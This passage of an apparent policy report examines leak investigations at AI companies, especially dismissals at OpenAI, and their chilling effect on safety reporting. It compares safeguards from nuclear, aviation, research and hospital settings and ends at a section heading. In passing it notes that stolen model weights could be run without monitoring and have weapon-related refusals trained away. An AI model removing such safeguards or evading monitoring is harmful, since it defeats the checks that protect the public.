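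Grittner and Johnson's *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* offers a closer parallel to a leak investigation. They studied Secure Communities, a US immigration enforcement program that was not aimed at people who complain about safety. According to Dahl and Knepper, Grittner and Johnson found that the program made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about working conditions and that injury rates then rose. A leak inquiry could similarly discourage safety reports without targeting them, though the effect would probably be smaller because deportation is a much more frightening threat than a meeting with corporate security.

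Surveys and case records suggest that people who fear retaliation often have reason to. Dahl and Knepper report that retaliation featured in 52% of sexual harassment charges in 2000 and 72% in 2015. These figures cover only people who went to a regulator, whose disputes were probably the worst ones. About 1 in 28 American workers a year say in anonymous surveys that they have experienced sexual harassment at work, but only about 1 in 11,000 files a charge. The gap is large, although many incidents would not meet the legal standard and some victims complain only to their employer.

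*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites an earlier survey of almost 4,000 employees, 59% of whom expected someone to reveal their identity even if they reported anonymously. The survey measured what employees expected, not how often anonymous reporters are exposed, but people decide whether to report based on what they expect. The result suggests that an anonymous channel alone won't reassure most people.

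*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organization, and more than 80% had reported externally by their last report. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and fear of it was a reason not to report in more than 40% of cases. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, which may be why they reported anyway.

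The sample can't show how many people stay silent, because everyone in it spoke up and became well known. Retaliation may have helped make some of them famous, so the rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers could be much lower. The shift toward reporting to outsiders does match earlier research on less famous cases, but people may have made that shift because they feared their employers or because their employers had ignored them.

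Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied data from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. In their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they report that companies whose use of these systems was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, these companies had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

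A company shouldn't take a large number of internal reports as evidence that it has more problems than its competitors. But the study's findings are correlations, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The study also doesn't test what happens when a company investigates the people who report. For an AI company, the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the risks that safety researchers worry about most, because those are catastrophes that haven't happened and so haven't led to lawsuits.

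### Evidence from AI companies

AIWI has been running an anonymous survey, with ethics approval from Coventry University, of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its topics include barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Participation is voluntary and respondents don't have to name their employer, so it may be hard to use the results to compare OpenAI before and after the dismissals. AIWI has also collected accounts from 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous insiders at AI and other large technology companies, but these can't show how common such experiences are.

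The reporting statistics that AIWI wants companies to publish would help, but the numbers would be too small to settle the question quickly. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million internal reports at organizations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three reports per 100 employees. At that rate, a group of 100 safety researchers would file about three reports a year. Even if the underlying rate never changed, the group's total would fall to an alarming one or zero in about 20% of years by chance.

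The remaining evidence is testimony, mostly from people with a stake in the dispute. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They had worked there until about a week earlier and probably still knew many of the people involved. But they had just lost their jobs, and they don't say how many colleagues told them this.

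OpenAI's denial that it punished anyone for speaking out is also testimony. Even if the denial is true, the dismissals could have frightened people who did not believe it. Forlini reports that OpenAI also responded with an internal memo, so staff may know more than outsiders. If the memo explained which rules the three had broken, it may have reassured some of their colleagues.

According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier before the dismissals. They were willing then to take a contentious public position on their own industry, but their signatures don't show whether they would do so now, or whether they would write down an awkward test result.

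### The case for investigating

AI companies have secrets worth stealing, some of them dangerous. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and could probably train away its refusals to help with weapons. Safety researchers have often asked for tighter security themselves, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in his memo to OpenAI's board.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. A company can't tell someone like him from an employee who is gathering evidence, as Margaret Mitchell reportedly was, without investigating. A policy of never investigating safety staff would also give spies a reason to apply for safety jobs.

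The alleged bugging at OpenAI makes the threat more concrete. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes a Justice Department press release, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room around September 30. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI determined that someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier.

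Prosecutors say security footage showed an engineer on several dates near the OpenAI conference room where a listening device was found, although he had no permission to enter it. They also say he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and the complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recorder. On October 5, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet and ID with a second, similar device. The FBI arrested him on October 9. Officials describe an effort to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He is presumed innocent, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment.

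If the allegations are true, OpenAI was right to worry about insiders and to investigate quickly. Its reported evidence came from a device behind a television, cameras, a bag and records of what the engineer had typed into software. None of it required asking safety researchers whom they talked to. This gives only limited support to the case for narrower investigations, because a leak in a private conversation may leave no such evidence, and a company sometimes has little choice but to ask people about their contacts.

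Investigations are also partly meant to deter leaks. A company wants anyone thinking of sending its designs to a competitor to expect an investigation, and leaks can damage safety work too, as the article about Astra may have done. The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have used a similar argument to lobby against bills with whistleblower protections, saying the bills could expose trade secrets. The argument is weak for confidential reports to officials and much stronger for public leaks of model designs, which can't be undone.

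Investigations also protect people accused in reports. If a researcher reports that a manager ordered a team to skip a safety test, the manager could lose their job. The manager is entitled to have someone hear their side and check the test records, which the researcher might have misread.

Credible investigations may encourage people to report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) argues that a company should know how it will deal with wrongdoers before it sets up a reporting system, partly because potential whistleblowers may care whether anyone is penalized. In the model, a company that acts on reports raises B.

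The best evidence for this comes from Heese and Leonelli's study of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA issued press releases about violations with penalties above a threshold but not about those below it. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where penalties fell above the threshold with counties where they fell below it, using 554 press releases and more than a million tips from 2003 to 2023. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. Inspections rose by about 14%, and injury rates were lower over the next two years.

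Heese and Leonelli found the increase mainly in states with high unionization, where workers probably had less to fear from their employers. It disappeared after about six months. Workers sent in more tips about the kind of violation in the press release but not about other kinds, so part of the increase seems to have come from workers learning what was worth reporting.

Workers learned from these press releases that a regulator had punished an employer for a danger, whereas they learn from a leak investigation that an employer has punished a worker. The study therefore gives little reason to expect leak investigations to encourage safety reports. It does suggest that an AI company could get more reports by telling staff what it found and fixed after an earlier one, as long as staff weren't too afraid of the company to report.

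## What safeguards have other industries adopted?

Nuclear plants, airlines, universities and hospitals all depend on employees to report dangers, and sometimes have to investigate those same employees. Their protections differ in who decides a case and what the employee receives. In each industry, outside pressure also gives the employer a reason to comply.

| Industry | Who decides the employee's case | Main protection | What makes employers comply |
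|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The employer | A check for retaliation before any punishment | The plant's operating license |
| Aviation | A committee of the airline, the union and the regulator | Limited immunity for people who report their own mistakes | The regulator and the union |
| University research | The university, with federal oversight | Access to the evidence and a chance to answer the draft findings | Federal research money |
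| Medicine | The hospital, usually after a hearing panel's recommendation | A hearing with a lawyer and witnesses | Immunity from damages for hospitals that offer one |

### Nuclear power: checking the punishment first

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every commercial reactor in the country, bars license holders and their contractors from punishing workers for raising safety concerns (10 CFR 50.7). The rule protects a worker who reports a possible violation to the employer or the NRC, refuses to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem, or testifies before Congress. Courts have required complaints to have a definite and specific link to nuclear safety, so one about a rude manager usually wouldn't qualify.

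The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a company or ban a manager from the industry, but it can't give a worker their job back. To seek reinstatement, the worker has 180 days to complain to the U.S. Department of Labor. In August 2019 the department ordered the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority to reinstate a woman it had dismissed and pay her $123,460 in back wages. She had raised technical concerns and taken part in an inquiry by the utility's own lawyers into whether staff were afraid to speak up. The department treated both as protected, which is useful for employees called as witnesses in internal investigations. An employer can contest such an order before an administrative judge.

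Most plants also have an employee concerns program, an office outside the normal chain of command that receives and investigates safety complaints. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) recommends that these programs protect people's identities and give them timely answers. It also suggests an appeal process for staff who think the company has dismissed their concern, and exit interviews to identify concerns that departing employees had not raised.

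The guidance's most distinctive idea is pre-discipline review, in which senior managers examine a proposed punishment before anyone carries it out. They ask four questions:

1. Has the employee done something the rule protects?
2. Would the proposed action harm the employee's pay, position or working conditions?
3. Does the company know about the protected activity, even if the employee's direct supervisor doesn't?
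4. Is there evidence that the activity led to the proposal?

Reviewers can then check whether the punishment matches normal practice and earlier cases, whether it fits the employee's past appraisals, and whether the supervisor seems to be rushing unnecessarily. A supervisor who wants to quickly dismiss someone with good appraisals would have to explain why.

Managers should also consider how the punishment will look to other employees. If colleagues might mistake a legitimate dismissal for retaliation, the guidance suggests delaying it for further investigation or explaining it to the workforce as far as privacy allows. Most retaliation laws don't address how a punishment affects colleagues.

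All of this guidance is voluntary. Pre-discipline review became compulsory at TVA only because the NRC ordered it.

### How the review failed at TVA

In December 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to review proposed punishments at its nuclear plants before carrying them out. TVA wrote a procedure for these reviews, according to an otherwise critical account, *Tennessee Valley Authority’s Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* (Lochbaum, 2017). But between November 2014 and August 2016, managers at the Watts Bar plant punished several employees and contractors without completing the required form. During that period the NRC also warned TVA that operators at Watts Bar were reluctant to raise safety concerns.

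The replacement order, the NRC's *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant; Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2017), was much more detailed. An executive review board, chaired by a vice president or someone more senior, had to examine every proposed unpaid suspension, dismissal for cause, no-fault termination and involuntary layoff. The board had to consider how each action would affect colleagues, even if the employee had never raised a concern. For three years, outside auditors would review all the cases, sit in on some of the board's meetings and make their findings available to the NRC.

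The order did not require the board to review paid leave or the decision to open an investigation. Both soon became central to a dispute that the NRC brought.

### When the company lawyers' inquiry was the alleged retaliation

According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), Erin Henderson, director of corporate nuclear licensing at the Tennessee Valley Authority, complained on March 9, 2018 that several colleagues were trying to intimidate and undermine her. They included Beth Wetzel, who worked under her, and Michael McBrearty, who worked at the Sequoyah plant. Henderson believed McBrearty was targeting her because she had started an investigation into his relationship with another employee. She also suspected that he and Wetzel had helped prompt Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections. Doing so would have been protected activity.

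John Slater, a lawyer in TVA's general counsel's office, investigated and concluded in May that McBrearty had harassed Henderson and retaliated against her. TVA put McBrearty on paid leave, and he resigned after 83 days to take another job.

Wetzel, meanwhile, had written to Joseph Shea, the vice president Henderson reported to. She said that Henderson, her boss, used human resources investigations, threats of drug tests and records from the entry gates as "punitive and retaliatory tools". Slater found some of this unsubstantiated and the rest too vague to pursue, and said it was disrespectful of Wetzel to repeat it. Other TVA lawyers then recommended dismissing Wetzel for harassing and retaliating against Henderson, and her claim about the investigations was part of the case against her.

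Shea took the proposal to the executive review board in September. The board asked whether Wetzel's protected activity had contributed to the proposal and decided that it hadn't. TVA dismissed her in January 2019, after she signed a separation agreement and then changed her mind.

The procedure had weaknesses in practice. Everyone on a typical board was a TVA employee, and one seat belonged to the general counsel's office, which had both investigated the complaint and recommended the dismissal. The board relied on an evaluation supplied by Shea, who wanted to dismiss Wetzel. It was also disputed whether the board knew that Wetzel had allegedly contacted the NRC. Reviewers who don't know about a protected report can't properly assess whether it influenced the punishment.

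The NRC's staff concluded that the process was a pretext. In August 2020 they banned Shea from NRC-licensed work for five years and proposed to fine TVA. That October, the NRC's *In the Matter of Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (2020) imposed a $606,942 penalty and treated the investigation itself as one of the harms TVA had done to McBrearty. The staff argued that TVA's lawyers had set out to gather one-sided evidence for a conclusion they had already reached.

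A panel of the NRC's administrative judges then found no evidence that the lawyers and the review board had acted as cover for Shea, and the commissioners agreed unanimously. In January 2021 the NRC staff dropped the actions against Shea and Henderson but kept pursuing TVA on the same theory. The pre-discipline review protected the manager, because the judges treated the board's approval as support for Shea's claim that he thought he was acting properly.

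On November 3, 2021, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board dismissed most of the case against TVA. The nuclear law covers only changes to an employee's "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges" of employment. The judges held that Henderson's complaint, the investigation, and leave on full pay had not changed any of these. The NRC's staff wanted the judges to ask whether the investigation would deter a reasonable worker from speaking up. The judges replied that this test came from a law with broader wording. They also asked how an employer could know whether a complaint rested on protected activity before investigating it.

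That last argument strongly supports an employer's decision to investigate a complaint, since Henderson was entitled to a hearing too, but it is weaker support for how the employer investigates. An employer that has read the complaint already knows that part of it concerns contact with a regulator, and can tell its investigators not to investigate that part.

The ruling on paid leave may also be less secure now. The judges relied on decisions that required a serious and tangible change in someone's job. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that under a discrimination law with almost the same wording, an employee needs to show only "some harm" to the terms of their employment. Someone kept away from work for 83 days could argue they meet that standard.

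The only question the judges left for a hearing was whether TVA had dismissed Wetzel partly for raising safety concerns. They called the evidence so far "scant" but thought the facts were in dispute. Five days later, NRC staff withdrew that claim as well in *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021), so the case ended without a decision on why Wetzel lost her job.

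### Does the nuclear system work?

The best example of success is the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, where an engineer, George Galatis, had spent years complaining about how the plant handled spent fuel. By the spring of 1996, all three reactors were shut down. The NRC then ordered the owner to fix how it treated employees who raised concerns, with oversight from an independent firm, before it could restart them. The first reactor restarted in 1998. The NRC could keep the reactors idle because they can't run without its permission, and this cost the owner far more than any fine for retaliation.

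Ordinary enforcement looks much less impressive. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* lists discrimination, the agency's term for retaliation, as the largest category of allegations. Only 41% of the retaliation claims about reactors described facts that, if true, would suggest a violation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC hadn't confirmed any of the claims made in 2024, though most of those worth investigating were still open. Among the stronger claims it had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. The report doesn't give the workers' reasons, though some may have found another job or lost patience.

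The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates. In 2024, eight of its 18 offers connected with retaliation claims led to an agreement to mediate. A settlement can help the worker quickly, but it stops the NRC from investigating the claim, so colleagues may never learn whether the employer did anything wrong.

Staff can distrust formal channels for raising concerns, as they did at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 20 allegations from people at the plant in 2024, compared with four the year before. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that most operators wouldn't take nuclear safety concerns to their managers. In four other departments, the 12 people interviewed felt free to speak up, but most hesitated to use the employee concerns program. A follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new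 problems.

TVA's record since 2021 is also mixed. NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which includes only claims that were plausible on their face, lists 88 for operating reactors from January 2022 to June 2026. TVA's three plants account for 14 of them, or 16%, although TVA runs only about 7% of the country's reactors. This could mean that TVA retaliates more, or that years of orders and training have made its staff more likely to complain.

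Inspections have been important because companies seldom report that they have stopped following their own procedures. Routine team inspections found the missing reviews at Watts Bar and the reluctance to use the concerns program at Saint Lucie. The NRC is now cutting these inspections back. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, teams will shrink from four members to two, visit every three years, and examine only the plant's program for correcting problems instead of four areas. It is unclear whether inspectors will still ask staff about retaliation. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the overall cut in routine inspection hours at 38% and justifies it by citing the industry's improved performance.

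### Aviation: reporting one's own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their errors. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for the program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

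Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA safety reports with their names on a detachable strip. Analysts read each report and may call the person who filed it for more details. They then return the strip as proof of filing, remove anything that could identify the person, and add the report to a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and says it has never exposed the identity of anyone who filed one.

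A pilot who files a safety report with NASA gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their license if they filed within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA hasn't found another violation by them in the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or pilots who lacked the necessary skills or qualifications. NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

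Removing names from reports makes it hard to fix a specific problem at one airline. Airlines therefore also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, which keep enough detail to act on. Each program operates under a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one member from each party handles the reports.

Suppose a first officer sets the wrong altitude and her plane descends 600 feet too low before the captain notices. Her report would go through roughly these steps:

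1. **Filing.** She reports the error within 24 hours of the end of her working day. The airline can send a copy to NASA at the same time, which preserves her right to the other immunity.
2. **Screening.** The airline's program manager logs the report, and at many airlines removes her name before the committee sees it.
3. **Acceptance.** The committee checks that she filed in time and that nothing excludes the report. The exclusions are crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety. An honest mistake qualifies.
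4. **Review.** The members work out what went wrong and try to agree on a remedy, such as a session in a flight simulator. If they can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides.
5. **Closure.** She completes the session and the committee closes the case. The FAA doesn't penalize her, and the airline can't use what she wrote to discipline her. If she refuses the training, the committee can reopen the case.

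If the captain hasn't filed a report, the committee can invite him to file one within 24 hours of hearing about the first officer's. This stops her honesty from exposing a colleague who didn't know anyone had reported the event.

Compared with the leak investigations at OpenAI, the program stands out because the employer has only one of the three seats and the exclusions are in writing before anyone files. But it mainly protects people who report their own errors. An airline worker who accuses the company of breaking safety rules depends on a separate whistleblower law, and cases under it can take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a complaint under that law in 2017, and the case was still open when he died in March 2024.

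Airlines and regulators have long said that most reports to these reporting programs describe events nobody else would have told them about. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by about 83% between 1998 and 2008, as the programs spread. Better warning equipment and training arrived in the same years, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

The clearest failures happened after people had reported a danger. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that voluntary reports and FAA data had shown dangerous encounters between helicopters and airliners there for years. In 85 cases between October 2021 and December 2024, they came within about 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The reporting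 system had protected the pilots who gave warnings, but the FAA hadn't moved the helicopter route.

The three-way committee also depends on the parties trusting each other. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the pilots' union disagreed over discipline, and programs at Delta and Comair broke down in the same period. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA's vague rules could let the programs become an amnesty for serious violations, and found that the agency made little use of the reports to spot national trends. Airlines and unions later revived the lapsed programs because neither wanted to lose the information they provided.

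### What the FAA must tell a pilot

A pilot who falls outside these programs may face an FAA investigation. In 2010 Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma landed his plane on a closed runway in Texas where people were working. He accepted remedial training but felt the FAA had treated him unfairly, and he wrote the Pilot's Bill of Rights, which Congress passed in 2012.

Under the Act, when the FAA investigates a pilot in a case that could affect their license, it must tell the pilot in writing:

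- what the investigation is about;
- that they don't have to answer the FAA's letter;
- that the FAA can't hold their silence against them;
- that it can use anything they do say as evidence;
- that they can see the releasable parts of the investigators' report and the relevant air traffic data.

The FAA has to tell the pilot that they can safely stay silent, which is close to the opposite of an *Upjohn* warning. The pilot normally gets 30 days with the air traffic data before the FAA can proceed, so they can check their memory against the recordings.

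The FAA can delay the notice if giving it would threaten the investigation, for example because the pilot might destroy evidence. The Act binds only the government, so an airline that questions its own pilot doesn't have to give any of these warnings, though a union contract may require something similar.

### University research: sharing the evidence

A scientist accused of faking results has more procedural rights than almost any other American employee under investigation. These rights come from Department of Health and Human Services rules, which were revised in September 2024. Universities had to follow the new version from January 2026. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but not honest mistakes, in research funded by the National Institutes of Health and other public health agencies.

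The university itself examines the allegation, in two stages. A short inquiry, normally limited to 90 days, decides whether the allegation deserves a full investigation. The investigation should then take no more than 180 days. Nobody with an unresolved personal, professional or financial conflict of interest may take part. The department's Office of Research Integrity reviews the result and can add federal penalties, such as a ban on research funding. The scientist can ask an administrative judge to review these penalties.

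**Notice.** The university must try to notify the accused scientist in writing by the time the inquiry begins. If investigators later add an allegation, they must give notice of that too, so the scientist shouldn't first learn of it from questions in an interview.

The university secures the relevant data, notebooks and computers by the time it gives the scientist notice, so the scientist can't alter them. It must then provide copies or supervised access where appropriate. A university that locked a scientist out of their account, as Google did to Margaret Mitchell, would still have to consider a request for copies.

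The rules also limit what investigators can conclude from missing records. Destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct only if the university shows that the scientist did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations, so routinely deleting old files for years beforehand wouldn't count.

In a full investigation, the university must record and transcribe every interview and let the interviewee correct the transcript, so no one has to rely on a lawyer's private summary of what they said. The accused scientist can't sit in on interviews with witnesses but must receive the transcripts.

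**Findings.** The scientist gets the draft report, with copies of the evidence behind it or supervised access to it, and has 30 days to comment. The university must consider those comments before it finishes the report. It also has the burden of proving that misconduct more likely than not occurred.

The university must also take reasonable and practical steps to protect witnesses, committee members and people who make allegations in good faith from retaliation. If it finds no misconduct, it must help restore the accused scientist's reputation when asked.

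Universities comply because they can't receive the department's research money without promising to follow the rules. The threat of losing that money is credible, since a large medical school may depend on hundreds of millions of dollars a year in federal grants.

The rules grew partly out of a notoriously mishandled case that began in 1986, when Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Boston, questioned data in a paper by her supervisor, Thereza Imanishi-Kari, and the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. O'Toole then struggled to find work in science. Federal investigators found Imanishi-Kari guilty of misconduct, but an appeals panel cleared her in 1996, partly because she finally had a full chance to examine the evidence. The process took ten years and badly damaged both women's careers.

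Two surveys for the Office of Research Integrity in the mid-1990s found that this pattern was common, if usually milder. Of 68 people who had reported misconduct, 69% said they had suffered some negative consequence. About 60% of scientists who had been accused and then cleared said the same. These surveys were small and are now old, but no study as good appears to have tested the current rules.

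Detailed procedures also don't help if a university is slow to use them. Joseph Thomas, a former research analyst at Duke University, sued Duke for using falsified lung research to win federal grants. In 2019 Duke paid $112.5 million to settle, and Thomas received more than $33 million of that. His fraud lawsuit relied on the courts and the prospect of a reward, not on the misconduct rules.

### Medicine: a hearing before the hospital acts

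Doctors usually need a hospital's permission, called privileges, to treat patients there. When other doctors doubt a doctor's competence, they carry out a peer review, which can lead the hospital to restrict or remove those privileges. The reviewers may be the doctor's rivals. In the early 1980s Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, sued the partners of a clinic he had declined to join, saying they had used peer review to drive him out. A jury agreed, and he won about $2 million.

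Congress worried that verdicts like this would stop doctors from reviewing each other honestly, so it passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. The act protects reviewers and hospitals from most claims for damages if they reasonably believe that they are acting to improve care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, and give the accused doctor adequate notice and a fair hearing. Courts presume that they met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

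The Act includes a model procedure that automatically counts as fair. The hospital first tells the doctor what it proposes to do and why, and the doctor has at least 30 days to request a hearing. The hospital must then give at least 30 days' notice of the hearing and a list of its expected witnesses. An arbitrator, a hearing officer or a panel hears the case. A hearing officer or panel member can't be in direct economic competition with the doctor.

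At the hearing, the doctor can bring a lawyer, call and cross-examine witnesses, present evidence, and get a copy of the record. Afterward the doctor receives the written recommendation and final decision, with the reasons for both. If patients might be in imminent danger, the hospital can suspend the doctor immediately and hold the hearing later. It can also suspend a doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates whether it needs to act.

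Hospitals don't have to follow this procedure, but those that skip it risk losing their immunity. Doctors need the protection because other hospitals will learn of a bad result. A hospital must report most restrictions lasting more than 30 days to a national data bank, which other hospitals check before granting privileges. It must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation.

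Critics say hospitals use "sham peer review" to remove doctors who complain about patient safety. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the records are mostly confidential and an accused hospital can point to some clinical error. The law also makes the claim hard to prove. In 1998 a Dallas hospital told Lawrence Poliner, a heart specialist, to accept limits on his practice or face suspension, and refused him time to consult a lawyer. He later got his privileges back, and a jury awarded him more than $360 million. The trial judge cut the award heavily, and in 2008 the Fifth Circuit threw it out. The court held that reviewers' legal immunity depends on whether their belief was objectively reasonable, so their motives didn't matter.

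The legal test therefore does not cover the reviewer's motive, which is what a critic of the hospital most wants examined. A reviewer who dislikes a doctor for reporting dangerous conditions can keep the immunity if the doctor also made a mistake that justified the action.

California gives such doctors another way to complain. Mark Fahlen, a kidney specialist in Modesto, reported nurses who he said had failed to follow his instructions and put patients at risk. When the hospital moved to end his privileges, a panel of doctors sided with him, but the hospital's board overruled them. In 2014 the California Supreme Court held that he could sue under a state law protecting hospital whistleblowers without first getting a court to overturn the board's decision.

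### Protected reports in hospitals

Hospitals, like airlines, collect reports of errors and near misses. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send these reports to outside patient safety organizations, which analyze them for patterns. The reports and the analysis are privileged and confidential. With narrow exceptions, patients can't obtain them for a lawsuit, and authorities can't use them to discipline the hospital or the doctor.

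The Act doesn't protect a patient's medical chart or other original records, so a hospital can't hide what happened by attaching the chart to a report. It also bars a hospital from punishing someone who reports in good faith to one of these organizations, or who gives the hospital information meant for one. An employee fired for doing either can sue for reinstatement and back pay.

Legal protection hasn't been enough to get most errors reported. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' reporting systems with the records of Medicare patients who had been harmed. Staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events. In about three-fifths of the unreported cases, staff hadn't thought they were supposed to report the event. Many of those employees may never have worried about retaliation, because nobody had told them clearly what counted as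 a safety problem.

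## Which of these safeguards would work at an AI company?

An AI company could adopt most of these safeguards without a new law, and none is very expensive for a company that trains frontier models. Making the company follow them when it suspects that someone has stolen its secrets is harder than getting it to adopt them. The first of the seven below might have prevented the most trouble at OpenAI.

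| Safeguard | Problem it answers | Main cost | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written list of permitted contacts with evaluators | Staff have to guess what they can say | Someone must update it and answer requests quickly | The company, or an evaluator through its contract |
| Written notice of the allegation | Witnesses become subjects without knowing it | Some loss of surprise | The company, an employment contract or a legislature |
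| Plain warning from every questioner | Employees mistake an investigator for a neutral person | Less candid answers | The company or a legislature |
| Independent lawyer at the company's expense | Nobody in the room advises the employee | Fees and a few days' delay | The company or an employment contract |
| Neutral examiner for personal devices | A search exposes family, doctors and other sources | Fees and perhaps a week | The company, a contract, or a court during a lawsuit |
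| Pre-discipline review | An annoyed manager can decide the case | Senior people's time | The board or a regulator |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Explanations stay vague or change | A document the employee can use in court | The board, a contract or a legislature |

### Who may talk to evaluators

Korbak and Balesni disagree with OpenAI mainly about what the company had allowed them to tell outsiders. A useful list of permitted disclosures would name the evaluators, the employees who can speak to them, the topics and the channels. It would also name someone who can approve anything else within a day or so, because evaluators follow up on whatever they find.

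OpenAI has since issued a rule of this kind. On November 16, about seven weeks after the dismissals, it announced that outside "embedded assessors" would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI pre-approves certain employees to talk to Apollo's team. Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

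This helps pre-approved researchers, who can point to a document instead of to "the norms of the time", but it does much less for anyone else. If an engineer who isn't on the list sees a monitor fail and discusses it with Apollo, OpenAI will presumably find out who she is. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

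A company can reasonably worry about hundreds of employees deciding for themselves which trade secrets an outsider needs, but it has more control over embedded assessors than over ordinary outsiders. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, and can request redactions before they publish, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. With those controls in place, the list could have an exception that lets any employee tell an assessor about a safety problem within the assessment's scope, without the assessor naming the employee. It should also promise a correction instead of a dismissal for a first honest mistake, because otherwise cautious people will avoid the assessors.

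### Notice and a plain warning

A notice can be two sentences long: "We are investigating whether you gave details of Astra's design to anyone outside the company in August. You are a subject of this investigation." If investigators find something else, they write a new notice, as universities must. The questioner then explains who they work for, what may happen if the employee refuses to answer, and that the company may pass the answers to the police. They should also say that the employee is free to talk to a regulator. A security officer can read this from a card, so the questioner doesn't need to be a lawyer.

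Notifying people under investigation could be disastrous in a real espionage case. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room allegedly returned there after staff had found the recorder. He probably would not have returned if OpenAI had notified everyone who might have planted it.

The rule therefore needs an exception like the one the FAA has for pilots who might destroy evidence. Someone outside the security team would approve the delay and record the reason, and the approval would expire after perhaps 14 days unless renewed. Meanwhile the company could copy everything on its own systems and cut off the suspect's access. The exception would not have justified silence at OpenAI's September meetings with the three researchers, because once a security officer has asked to see someone's phone, that person knows about the investigation.

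### A lawyer for the employee

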